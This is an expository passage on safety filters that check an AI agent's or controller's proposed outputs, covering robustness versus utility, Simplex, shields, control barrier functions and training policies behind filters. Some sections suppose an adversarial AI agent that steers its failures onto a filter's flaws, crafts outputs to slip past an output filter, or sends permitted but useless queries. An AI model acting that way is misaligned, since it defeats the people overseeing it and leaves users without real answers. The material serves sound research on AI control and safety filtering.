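# Safety filters that are robust to adversarial outputs and keep outputs useful

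## What a safety filter does and what is asked of it

A safety filter checks each output or action that a system proposes before it takes effect. It passes, changes, replaces or blocks the proposal so that a stated condition, called the property, always holds. The proposer is whatever sends the proposals, such as a model, a control program or a person. The idea of a safety filter comes from computer security and control engineering, and researchers now also apply it to AI models.

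Suppose a company lets an AI agent answer staff questions by writing queries to the customer database. The agent's queries should never alter or delete a record, so the company puts a filter between the agent and the database. The filter inspects each query and blocks any that would do more than read data. Here the agent is the proposer, "the query only reads data" is the property, and the database is the world. The filter needs no information about the staff member's question or how the agent works.

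The proposer can also be human. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then overrode the controls, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

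A filter can do four things with a proposal. If the agent writes a plain SELECT statement, which fetches records in the query language SQL, the filter passes it unchanged. If the agent writes a SELECT followed by a DELETE, the filter can remove the second statement. It can also replace the whole query with a fallback, such as a standard report that the database administrators wrote in advance. Finally, it can abstain by sending the database nothing, which counts as safe but not useful. A classifier in one scheme from MIT lecture notes can similarly abstain by outputting "I do not know".

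According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), most existing filters in control engineering either replace an unsafe action with a fallback or use optimisation to change it into a safe one. Abstaining often doesn't work in control, because a diving aircraft will hit the ground if the filter does nothing, whereas a database is unharmed when no query arrives.

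A safety filter for a physical system must also account for what will happen next. A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but it will. Hobbs and colleagues therefore separate the states that break no rule now from the smaller set of states from which the system can keep obeying the rules forever. For a car at distance *d* from the wall, with maximum braking deceleration *a*, the second set contains only speeds up to √(2*ad*). The filter must check that the car can still stop, because intervening after the collision is too late. The same problem arises in conversation. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that tells a child to put a bowl in the microwave, which does no harm until the child picks a metal bowl.

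### Robustness and utility

Write *x* for the situation, *y* for the proposal and *F*(*x*, *y*) for what the filter releases. Let *S*(*x*) be the set of outputs that satisfy the property in that situation. A filter is robust if

for every *x* and every *y*, *F*(*x*, *y*) ∈ *S*(*x*).

In a physical system, the statement covers only situations from which safety is still possible, because no filter can keep a speeding car from hitting a wall two feet away.

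Utility needs two more ingredients: a number *u*(*x*, *z*) for how useful output *z* is in situation *x*, and a distribution *D* from which situations and proposals come. The utility of the filter is then the average

*U*<sub>*D*</sub>(*F*) = E<sub>(*x*, *y*) ~ *D*</sub> [ *u*(*x*, *F*(*x*, *y*)) ],

and a filter preserves utility on *D* if this average comes close to what the best available safe outputs would have earned.

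Robustness must hold for every proposal, regardless of distribution, so one bad proposal that gets through refutes it, however rare that proposal is. Utility is defined over *D*, so a proposal with tiny probability hardly affects it. If the company replaces its agent, *D* changes. A proof of robustness still holds after the change, but the utility measured on last month's queries may no longer be accurate.

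Either demand is trivial to meet alone. A filter that replaces every query with "SELECT 1", which returns the number one, is perfectly robust. As Bajcsy and Fisac remark about merely avoiding failures, "we could simply not turn it on". The identity map, which releases every proposal unchanged, preserves all of the agent's usefulness. If last month's log contains only queries that read data, the identity map shows zero violations in a test on that log, just as a robust filter would.

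Non-trivial robust filters exist, at least in theory. Bajcsy and Fisac build one from three parts. A fallback policy aims only to avoid failure. A monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep the system safe after the proposed action. An intervention scheme lets the action through if it passes this check and otherwise substitutes one that does, such as the fallback's own action. If the monitor accepts the starting state, the system never enters the failure set, whatever task policy the AI follows and whatever people do within stated bounds. The proof is by induction. Every action the filter lets through leaves the fallback able to keep the system safe, so the filter can accept at least one action at the next step. The theorem holds even for a poor fallback, but a poor fallback can keep the system safe from fewer states, so the filter has to intervene more often.

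The guarantee holds for all proposals, but it depends on assumptions about the rest of the system. In Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem, the failure set contains the states that the AI system's own internal representation marks as possible failures, so the theorem guarantees nothing about an injury to the user that a chatbot cannot detect. The guarantee also depends on how the policy's terms are defined. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example of a policy that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file, and notes that there may be many ways to send a message, some of them buried deep in the system. The database filter has the same problem, because in some database systems a SELECT can call a stored function that writes data. Schneider also requires isolation, meaning that the monitored program cannot alter the monitor. For robots, the survey *Physical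 AI* (2026) adds the need for up-to-date estimates of the system's state, corrective actions that the machine can physically carry out, and a fallback for when the filter's own optimisation fails.

### Where the two demands come from

Schneider studied monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when the next step would break the policy. He showed that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are properties whose every violation has happened after some finite number of steps. "No message after a file read" is one example. "Every customer who pays gets served" is not a safety property, because after any finite number of steps the seller might still serve the customer later. "The agent eventually gives a useful answer" fails for the same reason, so a monitor of this kind cannot guarantee usefulness by halting the agent. Schneider also noted that a monitor enforcing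 a stricter policy enforces the original one too, so the original can be enforced trivially by permitting no execution at all.

The explicit pair of demands appears in Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, which became a journal article in 2005. Their monitors can do more than halt a program. They can suppress single actions, insert new ones, or both. Ligatti and colleagues ask two things of any such mechanism:

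- **Soundness:** all observable outputs obey the property.
- **Transparency:** the mechanism preserves the meaning of executions that already obey the property.

They define a strict and a looser version of transparency. The strict version requires the monitor to release each valid action before it considers the next. The looser version allows any equivalent sequence, so a monitor may, for instance, drop a second command to close a file that is already closed. They say that a mechanism with only soundness enforces the property "conservatively", and they note that it can enforce any property by always emitting the same stream of actions, though often not usefully.

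Soundness is the same property as robustness. Transparency is also a "for all" statement, but it is weaker than utility in an important respect: it covers only executions that were acceptable to begin with and doesn't restrict what the mechanism does with the others. For example, a transparent database filter must pass every pure SELECT, but it may replace every mixed query with "SELECT 1". If the agent mostly writes mixed queries, most of the results the staff receive will just be the number 1.

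Control engineers arrived at a similar arrangement while seeking better performance. Lui Sha published the Simplex architecture in 2001. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of the first and the features of the second. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with sorting. A programmer has a fast sorting program that can't be verified and a slow, verified one, bubble sort. The fast program can rearrange the items in a list but cannot add, delete or alter them. A checker then tests whether the result is in order, which takes time proportional to the length of the list. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or overruns a timer, bubble sort sorts the list instead.

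The combined system sorts correctly whatever the fast component is, even a person sorting by hand, and a faster verified sorter would raise its minimum speed. Sorting is an easy case because any output that satisfies the property is also the answer the user wanted, so only speed is at stake. In contrast, satisfying the property "the query only reads data" is far from enough to make a query useful.

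In flight control nobody can check whether a command is correct, so Simplex instead rejects any command that might take the aircraft outside the region where the simple controller can keep it stable. It accepts all other commands, correct or not. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated main controller should stay within the stability envelope of a secondary controller based on the older 747's control laws.

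*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) includes both demands in the specification from which an algorithm builds the filter, or shield. Its running example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The two roads must never have green together, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green may not switch from one road to the other without a moment of red for both. A shield that always shows red on both roads obeys all three rules. The paper excludes that solution by requiring the shield to deviate from the controller only if necessary and as little as possible.

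A small lookup table is enough for the first two rules. The third requires the shield to keep track of the past, which makes minimal deviation harder to achieve. Suppose the farm road has green and the controller then wrongly outputs green for both roads. The shield can correct this to green for the farm road alone or to red for both. A correct controller might have given either output, and if the shield assumes the wrong one, it may later change correct outputs. Their algorithm therefore tracks both possibilities until the controller's next outputs show which one is right. It finds the shield by solving a game in which the opponent picks the inputs and the controller's outputs, and the shield must respond to each move without breaking a rule.

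Bloem and colleagues guarantee minimal deviation only when violations are far enough apart. After a violation, the shield may deviate from the controller for at most *k* consecutive steps. If a second violation occurs during that recovery period, the shield enters a fail-safe mode in which it still enforces the rules but no longer tries to stay close to the controller. In the basic construction, it never leaves that mode. Bloem and colleagues justify this by assuming that violations are rare, which is fair for hardware bugs. But a proposer could deliberately produce two violations in quick succession, and the shield would then keep enforcing the rules without the guarantee of minimal deviation. The traffic-light shield avoids this problem because it needs only *k* = 1, for which the fail-safe mode can't be reached. A variant of the method avoids it by restarting the recovery period after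 a second violation.

The same two requirements appear in later papers. *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (2019) treats correctness as a hard requirement and minimises the total number of output bits that the shield changes. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines a perfect filter as one that changes an action only if the action would take the system out of the largest set of states from which it can be kept safe forever. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026), a monitor for robots that work beside people, has machine-checked proofs that it always selects an action the policy permits and that no permitted action would be a milder intervention. All of these measure how little the filter interferes. That is a proxy for usefulness, and how good a proxy it is depends on the proposer.

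### Three kinds of proposer

Some proposers are trained with the filter already in place. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robot policies behind the same filter that will guard them in use. Each policy experiences the effects of the filter's interventions during training and learns tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. This is the most favourable case for utility, because the proposals the filter receives in use resemble those that shaped the policy.

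Other proposers are unfamiliar rather than adversarial. The company with the database might switch to a newer model that writes long nested queries, which the filter blocks because it cannot parse them. No record is at risk, but the staff stop getting answers. The old utility figure no longer applies because it was an average over the previous model's queries. Designers can try to detect such a shift. For example, *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) scores, from 0 to 1, how far the policy should be trusted given the available information.

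An adversarial proposer chooses its proposals for their effect on the filter. The alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes in its research agenda that learning theory typically guarantees success at a rate of 1 − ε and treats the failures as if they fell at random according to the data distribution. In the worst case for safety, according to the agenda, a capable model controls where they fall. If the database filter misjudges one in 10,000 ordinary queries, an unfamiliar agent might hit the flaw more or less often than that, but an adversarial agent that has found the flaw can send the same query every time. The 99.99% accuracy then offers no protection, and only the "for all" statement covers this case.

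"Adversarial outputs" are outputs of the filtered system itself. The more familiar concern in machine learning is adversarial inputs, such as prompts or images that an outsider crafts to make a model misbehave. Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) distinguish filters that screen a language model's prompts from filters that screen what it generates. A filter on the model's outputs may have to deal with text that the model composed to get past it. Existing defences do not automatically carry over to that task, and UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* observes that safeguards against misuse are not designed to resist deliberate subversion by a misaligned AI system. A bad output can also result from a hostile user's prompt or an ordinary bug. Robustness requires a safe release for every *y*, whatever its cause, so nobody has to determine first whether the proposer is hostile.

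## How a filter can keep its guarantee and still produce useless outputs

A robust filter rules out some outputs. The proposals, the fallback and the way the filter picks its corrections determine which of the permitted outputs it releases. Any of these can make the results useless while the guarantee still holds.

### The fallback takes over

The company's database filter could return an empty result as its fallback. With the agent the company built it for, 98% of queries only read data, and the filter would return an empty result for the other 2%. Of the read-only queries, 95% give the staff member a useful answer, so 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1% of all results would be useful.

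The company then switches to a new agent that often creates temporary tables while working out its answers, so only 20% of its queries purely read data. If 95% of those are still useful, the useful share falls to 0.20 × 0.95 = 19%. An adversarial agent can lower the share further by sending only harmless, pointless queries, such as a request for today's date. The filter passes them all because they break no rule.

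| Proposer | Intervention rate | Useful results |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar agent | 2% | 93.1% |
| New agent | 80% | 19% |
| Adversarial agent | 0% | 0% |

The filter enforces its property perfectly in all three rows, and the row with the fewest interventions has the worst results. Conversely, in Sha's sorting example, a fast program that was always wrong would produce an intervention rate of 100%, yet the user would still get a correctly sorted list every time, only later. So the intervention rate does not measure utility, which depends on the outputs the user receives.

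Filters for physical systems often fall back in stages. At each step, the algorithm in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) searches for a safe plan that starts as close as possible to the proposed action and ends in a region where a simple controller can keep the system safe. If the search fails, the algorithm plans over the steps left from its last successful plan. If it keeps failing until those steps run out, the simple controller takes over, and its only function is to keep the system safe.

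### The proposals change

The new agent in the example cost the company 74.1 percentage points of useful results. There is a general limit on how much damage such a change can do. Let the loss ℓ(*z*) be a number between 0 and 1 for each combination *z* of situation and proposal, for instance 0 if the released result is useful and 1 if it is not. Let *P* be the old distribution of these combinations and *Q* the new one. The total variation distance TV(*P*, *Q*) is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to the same event. That event consists of all the *z* that are more likely under *Q* than under *P*. Then

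E<sub>*Q*</sub>[ℓ] − E<sub>*P*</sub>[ℓ] = Σ<sub>*z*</sub> (*Q*(*z*) − *P*(*z*)) ℓ(*z*) ≤ Σ<sub>*z*: *Q*(*z*) > *P*(*z*)</sub> (*Q*(*z*) − *P*(*z*)) = TV(*P*, *Q*).

The inequality holds because dropping the negative terms and replacing ℓ(*z*) by 1 in the remaining terms cannot lower the sum. The expected loss under *Q* is therefore at most the expected loss under *P* plus the total variation distance.

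Suppose the two agents differ only in how often they write three kinds of query: useful reads, useless reads, and queries that do more than read. The shares are 93.1%, 4.9% and 2% for the old agent, and 19%, 1% and 80% for the new one. Only the last kind became more common, by 78 points, so the total variation distance is 0.78. The loss rose by 74.1 points, slightly less than the bound allows, because useless reads became rarer. If every read had been useful, the loss would have risen from 2% to 80%, exactly the rise the bound allows. So the total variation distance alone can't give a better bound.

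If an adversarial agent sends only a query that the old agent never wrote, the distance between the two agents is 1. The bound then allows a loss of 1, so it is uninformative. Robustness doesn't depend on this bound, because it holds for every proposal.

Small differences also add up when an agent acts many times. If a new agent picks a different action from the old one with probability 2% at each step, the distance between whole runs of 50 steps can reach 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.64. The filter itself can cause such a shift, because each override may leave the proposer in a situation it would never have reached alone. However, this bound is a worst case, and we would have to measure real robots and chatbots to know how much utility they lose.

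### The nearest safe action leads nowhere

Changing each unsafe proposal as little as possible may not avoid poor fallbacks, because a small change to the action can still have a large effect on where the system ends up. Hobbs and colleagues give minimal change as the second aim of a safety filter, after safety itself, and note that engineers commonly measure the change by the size of the difference between the proposed and the actual input.

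The standard tool for such filters is the control barrier function. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, define it for systems whose rate of change depends linearly on the action *u*, apart from a term that depends only on the state. The safe set contains the states *x* with *h*(*x*) ≥ 0. The function *h* is a control barrier function if in every state some action achieves

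d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*(*x*)),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Well inside the safe set, *h* may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge, where *h* = 0, it may not fall at all. A filter built on this condition solves a small optimisation problem, a quadratic program, at every moment. Among all actions that meet the condition, it picks the one closest to the proposal.

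Now let a robot move in the plane and set its own velocity *u* directly. A round obstacle of radius 1 sits at the origin, so *h*(*x*) = |*x*|² − 1. The goal is at (3, 0), directly behind the obstacle, and the robot's controller proposes the velocity (1, 0). Since *h* changes at the rate 2*x*·*u*, the filter with α(*h*) = *h* solves

minimise |*u* − (1, 0)|² subject to 2*x*·*u* ≥ −(|*x*|² − 1).

At (−1, 0), where the robot touches the obstacle, the constraint becomes −2*u*<sub>1</sub> ≥ 0, so the robot may not move right. The permitted velocity closest to the proposed (1, 0) is (0, 0), so the robot stops. The filter then computes the same answer at every later step, and the robot stays safe but never moves again. Moving up along the obstacle at velocity (0, 1) would also be safe and would lead around to the goal, but the filter outputs (0, 0) because it is at distance 1 from the proposal,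 while (0, 1) is at distance √2.

A robot that approaches along the line never reaches the obstacle. At (−*s*, 0), the filter limits its forward speed to (*s*² − 1)/(2*s*). This limit takes effect about 2.4 units from the origin. It falls to 0.75 at distance 2 and about 0.1 at distance 1.1, so the robot keeps slowing down.

With this controller, a robot that starts slightly above the line slides up and over the obstacle, so it fails only if it starts exactly on the line. Some other controllers fail from many more starting points. Suppose the proposed velocity is (3 − *x*<sub>1</sub>, −7*x*<sub>2</sub>), which corrects sideways errors seven times as strongly as forward ones. Without an obstacle, this controller brings the robot to the goal from any starting point. With the obstacle and the filter, a robot that touches the obstacle less than 60 degrees from (−1, 0) slides back to (−1, 0) and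 stays there. The same kind of trap appears whenever the sideways correction is more than four times as strong as the forward one.

Reis and colleagues studied this effect in a program that also contains a soft constraint for progress towards the goal. This constraint uses a control Lyapunov function, which is smallest at the goal and which the controller tries to decrease. They proved where the combined system can have unwanted equilibria, or stuck points. For a robot that sets its own velocity, the stuck points at the obstacle's edge are places where the gradients of the Lyapunov function and the barrier function are parallel. They also showed that such a point attracts nearby trajectories if, roughly, the level curve of the Lyapunov function bends more sharply there than the obstacle does. In their simulation with one round obstacle, a robot that started at (4, 4), far from the obstacle,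 got stuck on top of it.

In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed the plain filter, without the extra constraint. Under their condition, the robot above gets stuck exactly where the proposed velocity points straight into the obstacle. The choice of *h* or α does not affect this, so making the filter brake earlier or later removes no stuck points. For a system in the plane with one bounded obstacle, they proved that if each stuck point is either attracting or a saddle, saddles outnumber attracting points by one, so the total is odd. Only trajectories from special starting points end at a saddle. The controller with the sideways factor of 7 fits this result, with one attracting point at (−1, 0) and two saddles, 60 degrees to either side.

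No tuning can remove every stuck point. If every starting position led smoothly to the goal, the motion would continuously shrink the whole safe region to a point, which is topologically impossible for a plane with a hole in it. The best one can expect around an obstacle is a single unstable stuck point, which is fairly harmless in practice because a little noise pushes the robot off the line that leads to it. An attracting stuck point is much worse because it traps the robot from a whole region of starting positions. An adversarial proposer doesn't need a stuck point of either kind, because it can aim at the obstacle from wherever the robot is.

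A robot can also keep moving without ever reaching its goal. Mestres and colleagues constructed a three-dimensional case where the filtered system circles forever on the surface of a ball, whatever the choice of *h* and α. In other cases the state grows without bound. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) shows that even a stable linear system with a single linear constraint may reach its goal, get stuck or diverge once a filter is added. According to *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* (2026), the filtered motion is still not fully understood even for most of the simplest systems and constraints. Filters that bar individual tokens, the pieces of text a language model writes one at a time, cause a related distortion, because the best permitted next token can lead to a poor text.

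### Remedies and the information they need

Reis and colleagues proposed the first of several remedies, a modified program that rotates the goal function near the obstacle so that the two gradients cannot line up. They proved that no stuck points remain on the edge of the safe set if the barrier function is convex and the system has enough independent controls. In *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, Tan and Dimarogonas (2021) located all possible equilibria for a broader class of systems and proposed another modified program.

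Some methods for breaking deadlocks can weaken the safety guarantee. Reis and Aguiar (2024), in *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework*, discuss an earlier method that perturbs the safety constraints. They point out that if the deadlock occurs at the edge of the safe set, the perturbation can let the system leave the set. Their own method instead reshapes the goal function to try to make it compatible with the obstacles, so that no stuck point attracts the system. They derived conditions for compatibility when the goal function and the functions describing the obstacles are quadratic.

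A more direct idea is to make the robot go around the obstacle. In *Using Circulation to Mitigate Spurious Equilibria in Control Barrier Function*, Gonçalves, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023) add a constraint that forces a minimum speed along the obstacle's surface when the robot is close to it. At (−1, 0), a minimum upward speed of 0.5 would change the filtered velocity from (0, 0) to (0, 0.5). The designer must choose a direction of circulation in advance, which is easy in the plane but harder in higher dimensions. In spaces with an odd number of dimensions, the hairy ball theorem rules out a continuous choice of direction all around a ball. Even in the plane, the robot can get stuck at the distance where the forced circulation fades out if the proposal there points exactly against the circulation. The constraint also overrides some safe proposals.

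Looking further ahead also helps. In *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies*, Vats, Xia and Figueroa (2026) keep the ordinary barrier constraint and add a second one on the robot's smallest clearance from the obstacle along the path it is predicted to follow without a filter. At the stuck point this clearance is negative, because the path runs through the obstacle, and the second constraint requires it to increase. Standing still does not increase it, so the robot has to move sideways. Where the path could clear the obstacle on either side, the method always picks the same side. This makes the filtered velocity jump from one value to another across a line, so the method avoids a limitation that applies only to continuous motion.

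Vats and colleagues tested the look-ahead constraint on a robot arm in three tasks, including pouring and placing a bottle on a shelf. Neither their filter nor an ordinary distance-based one allowed a collision. The look-ahead filter began correcting the motion 0.9 to 2.1 seconds before the closest approach, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the distance-based filter, and the arm moved more smoothly. In the pouring task, the look-ahead filter cut jerk, a measure of sudden changes in acceleration, from 1,104 to 281 metres per second cubed. In a simulation where the unfiltered path only grazed the obstacle, the look-ahead filter never intervened, while the distance-based filter made an unnecessary correction.

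These gains depend on predicting what the robot's policy will do next. Vats and colleagues assume a fixed policy that uses only the current state and makes the robot settle at its target. If the policy changes, the ordinary constraint still prevents collisions, but the predicted path is wrong and the argument that the robot escapes no longer holds.

In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) adjust the controller and the filter's settings together. In a simulation with five elliptical obstacles, the original controller had three stuck points that attracted nearby trajectories. After the adjustment, only unstable stuck points remained, and every sampled start led to the goal. This works only if the designer can change the controller.

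### Repeated overrides cause oscillation

A filter can also spoil the results by intervening repeatedly. Suppose a drone's controller steers towards a point beyond a boundary the drone must not cross. The filter pushes the drone back, the controller steers towards the boundary again, and the drone starts to swing back and forth, which engineers call chattering.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, trace the problem to filters that minimise only the next correction. Such a filter lets a drone come very close to the boundary, because no correction is necessary yet, and then has to make a large one. Their filter simulates the controller for several steps and minimises the sum of the corrections over all of them, so it intervenes earlier and more gently. It keeps the same safety constraints and the same proof that it can always find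 a safe plan. On a small real drone, looking ten steps ahead reduced the average swing near the boundary from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm.

Chattering can undermine the guarantee as well as the performance. The guarantee depends on a known limit on the error of the drone's mathematical model. Engineers estimate that limit from ordinary flight, so it may be too low for the rapid input changes that chattering produces. The drone could then cross the boundary even though the filter works as designed.

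An older remedy penalises rapid changes in the input. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues object that this also alters quick manoeuvres that were safe. Their filter leaves those manoeuvres unchanged, but it must be able to run the controller in simulation, and its predictions would be wrong if the controller behaved differently in reality.

### The property leaves out the purpose

A filter for an AI coding agent might accept a program only if it comes with a proof that the program never reads or writes outside its own memory. The empty program passes because it reads and writes nothing, so an agent could answer every request with an empty program and the filter would accept them all.

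In Sha's sorting example, a fast program that could also delete items would pass the test for correct order by always returning an empty list. A complete test would also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. Nobody can write a complete test for "a helpful answer to the staff member's question".

Control problems fall in between, because a target state is easy to write down. Reis and Aguiar describe the two requirements as safety, which means avoiding undesired situations, and liveness, which means eventually reaching a desired one. In control, liveness means converging to the target. Schneider's monitors could not enforce liveness by halting a program, but a filter that can act on its own has more options.

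Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024) built such a filter in *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*. At each step it computes a plan that obeys the constraints and ends in a safe region around the target. Each plan has a penalty that grows with the distance of its states from the target. Among the plans whose penalty is below a bound, the filter picks the one whose first action is closest to the proposal. After each step it lowers the bound by at least a set fraction of the penalty for that step. The rest of the old plan, followed by one step from a simple controller, always satisfies the new bound, so the filter always has a plan available.

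Milios and colleagues proved that the system then converges to the target for every sequence of proposals, if it starts in a state from which a safe plan exists. An adversarial proposer can delay convergence but cannot prevent it. The designer decides how much delay to allow by choosing how quickly the bound falls. A slower fall gives the proposer more freedom but makes the guaranteed progress slower.

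The proof requires the filter to start with a model of the system and a target. Because the filter has its own plan for reaching the target, it gets there even when the proposals are hostile.

### A filter cannot add competence that it lacks

The same reasoning limits every filter. Suppose the proposer sends the same worthless output *y*<sub>0</sub> in every situation. The filter then releases *F*(*x*, *y*<sub>0</sub>), which depends only on the situation *x*, so its utility is whatever it can achieve without help. Therefore, no filter can guarantee, for every proposer, more utility than it could deliver with no proposer. If a company required its database filter to return useful answers whatever the agent sent, the filter would have to be able to answer the questions itself, and the company would not need the agent.

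This limit is very low for the original database filter. The filter never receives the staff member's question, so if the proposals carry no information, it can only give everybody the same response. Suppose the company gives it the question and a set of standard reports that answer 30% of questions. The filter can then guarantee answers to at most 30% of questions, no matter which agent makes the proposals.

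If the filter intervenes only when a query breaks the safety property, it passes all of the adversarial agent's pointless queries, because they are all permitted. The useful share stays at zero, although the standard reports would have achieved 30%. To do better, the filter would have to recognise useless queries and replace them even though they are safe. Similarly, an onboard route planner could take the stuck robot around the obstacle, but the filter never switches to the planner because standing still breaks no rule.

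Given these limits, a demand for utility needs a baseline, a standard that the filtered system should come close to. Three are in use:

- The best safe policy is the one with the highest average utility among all policies that always obey the property. If the best possible read-only agent could answer 96% of the staff's questions, the familiar agent with its filter falls 2.9 points short, and the new agent falls 77 points short. No filter can promise to come close to this baseline for every proposer, so it suits cases where the proposer is capable and can adapt to the filter.
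- The fallback alone is a baseline that a filter can meet for every proposer, if necessary by ignoring the proposals. On its own the demand is too easy, so it makes sense only together with a second one, that the filter should benefit from good proposals. Sha's sorting system meets both demands.
- A group of trustworthy models can serve as the baseline when the filter receives proposals from several models, some of them trustworthy, and nobody knows which. The released output should then be about as useful as what the trustworthy ones would have supplied. Here the competence comes from the group, so the filter needs little of its own, but the demand depends on an assumption about how many members are trustworthy. It also rules out a filter that abstains at every disagreement, since a single adversarial member could then silence the whole group by always dissenting.

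## Training a system together with its filter

In most of the failures above, designers added the filter after building the controller or agent. The robot in front of the round obstacle keeps proposing to drive straight ahead because it never learned that the filter would stop it. A policy trained with the filter in place can learn to propose a way around the obstacle. Under certain assumptions, such a policy eventually performs as well as any safe policy could, which is the strongest argument that filtering need not reduce performance.

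The usual learning method is reinforcement learning. A policy tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually changes to collect a higher total reward, called the return. Suppose a delivery robot has three options. A shortcut across a railway line is worth 10 to the company, but a train may hit the robot. A detour over a bridge is safe and worth 5, and stopping is worth 0. The filter replaces the shortcut with a stop and passes the other two proposals.

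| Proposal | Return without the filter | Return with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | 0 |
| Detour | 5 | 5 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |

A policy trained without the filter learns to take the shortcut. Once the company installs the filter, the filter stops every attempt, so the return is 0. A policy trained with the filter learns from the right-hand column, so it chooses the detour and earns 5, the best safe result. This policy needs no information about trains or how the filter works.

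### The perfect filter

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen, Hu and Fisac) turns this idea into a theorem. Its failure set contains every state that must never occur, such as a car touching a wall. A set of states is controlled-invariant if some policy, starting from any state in the set, can keep the system there forever, whatever random events occur. Ω\* is the largest controlled-invariant set that contains no failure states. From any state outside Ω\*, every policy has some chance of ending in failure.

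For the car approaching a wall, the speed limit √(2*ad*) marks the edge of Ω\*. If the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared, the limit is 20 metres per second at a distance of 40 metres.

An action is safe in state *s* if every state it can lead to lies in Ω\*. Let *A*<sub>safe</sub>(*s*) be the set of these actions. A perfect filter φ meets two conditions in every state *s* in Ω\*:

- φ(*s*, *a*) ∈ *A*<sub>safe</sub>(*s*) for every action *a*;
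- φ(*s*, *a*) = *a* for every *a* in *A*<sub>safe</sub>(*s*).

The first condition is robustness, and the second is that the filter must not change an action that is already safe. A filter that limited the car to 10 metres per second at a distance of 40 metres would be robust but not perfect. The definition doesn't specify which safe action should replace an unsafe one, so a perfect filter may brake, stop or pick the nearest safe action.

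### The theorem and its proof

Reinforcement learning usually models the world as a Markov decision process. When the policy takes action *a* in state *s*, it receives a reward *r*(*s*, *a*), and the next state is *s*′ with probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*). A reward that arrives *t* steps later counts only γ<sup>*t*</sup> as much, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. In the filtered process, the filter becomes part of the environment:

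*P*<sub>φ</sub>(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = *P*(*s*′ | *s*, φ(*s*, *a*)) and *r*<sub>φ</sub>(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, φ(*s*, *a*)).

Oh and colleagues assume that a perfect filter exists, that every training episode starts in Ω\*, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the filter nor the rules of the environment change over time. The theorem then has three parts:

1. Safe learning: the system stays in Ω\* throughout training, whatever policies the learning algorithm tries.
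2. Convergence: an algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes of this kind also converges on the filtered one.
3. Optimality: if a policy comes within ε of the best possible return in the filtered process, then the same policy, run through the same filter in the real environment, is safe and comes within ε of the best safe policy.

Safe learning follows by induction, as in Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem. The filtered process is an ordinary decision process with bounded rewards, so existing convergence proofs apply to it if it meets their side conditions, such as sufficient exploration.

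For optimality, let *V*(*s*) be the best return available from state *s*. In the filtered process it satisfies

*V*(*s*) = max<sub>*a* ∈ *A*</sub> [ *r*(*s*, φ(*s*, *a*)) + γ E *V*(*s*′) ],

where *A* contains all actions and the maximum is strictly a supremum. For the best safe policy in the original process, the equation is

*V*(*s*) = max<sub>*a* ∈ *A*<sub>safe</sub>(*s*)</sub> [ *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ E *V*(*s*′) ].

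As *a* runs through all actions, φ(*s*, *a*) runs through exactly the safe ones, so both maxima are taken over the same actions. Because of discounting, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the two best returns are equal. In the robot example, the best return is the larger of 5 and 0, both in the filtered process and when the robot chooses freely between the detour and the stop.

The proof also shows why the fallback can be crude, since the best policy can always propose the best safe action itself and never needs a good correction. The guarantees are much weaker for a policy that isn't retrained. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026), for example, bounds the loss of return by an amount that grows with how far the filter shifts the policy's behaviour.

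The same argument works for a filter that is safe but too cautious, as long as it leaves unchanged every action it could output. Training then finds the best policy among those the filter permits. If the robot's filter also blocked the bridge, the best return would be 0, and further training couldn't raise it.

### Tests in simulation

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on a small simulated car with two independently driven wheels in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed target without hitting any of four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it had to follow a circle as fast as possible inside a square wall. Each observation contained 72 numbers in the Goal task and 40 in the Circle task. Exact methods for computing Ω\* become impractical beyond about six continuous dimensions, so the researchers trained a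 neural network to learn a fallback policy and an estimate of which states are safe.

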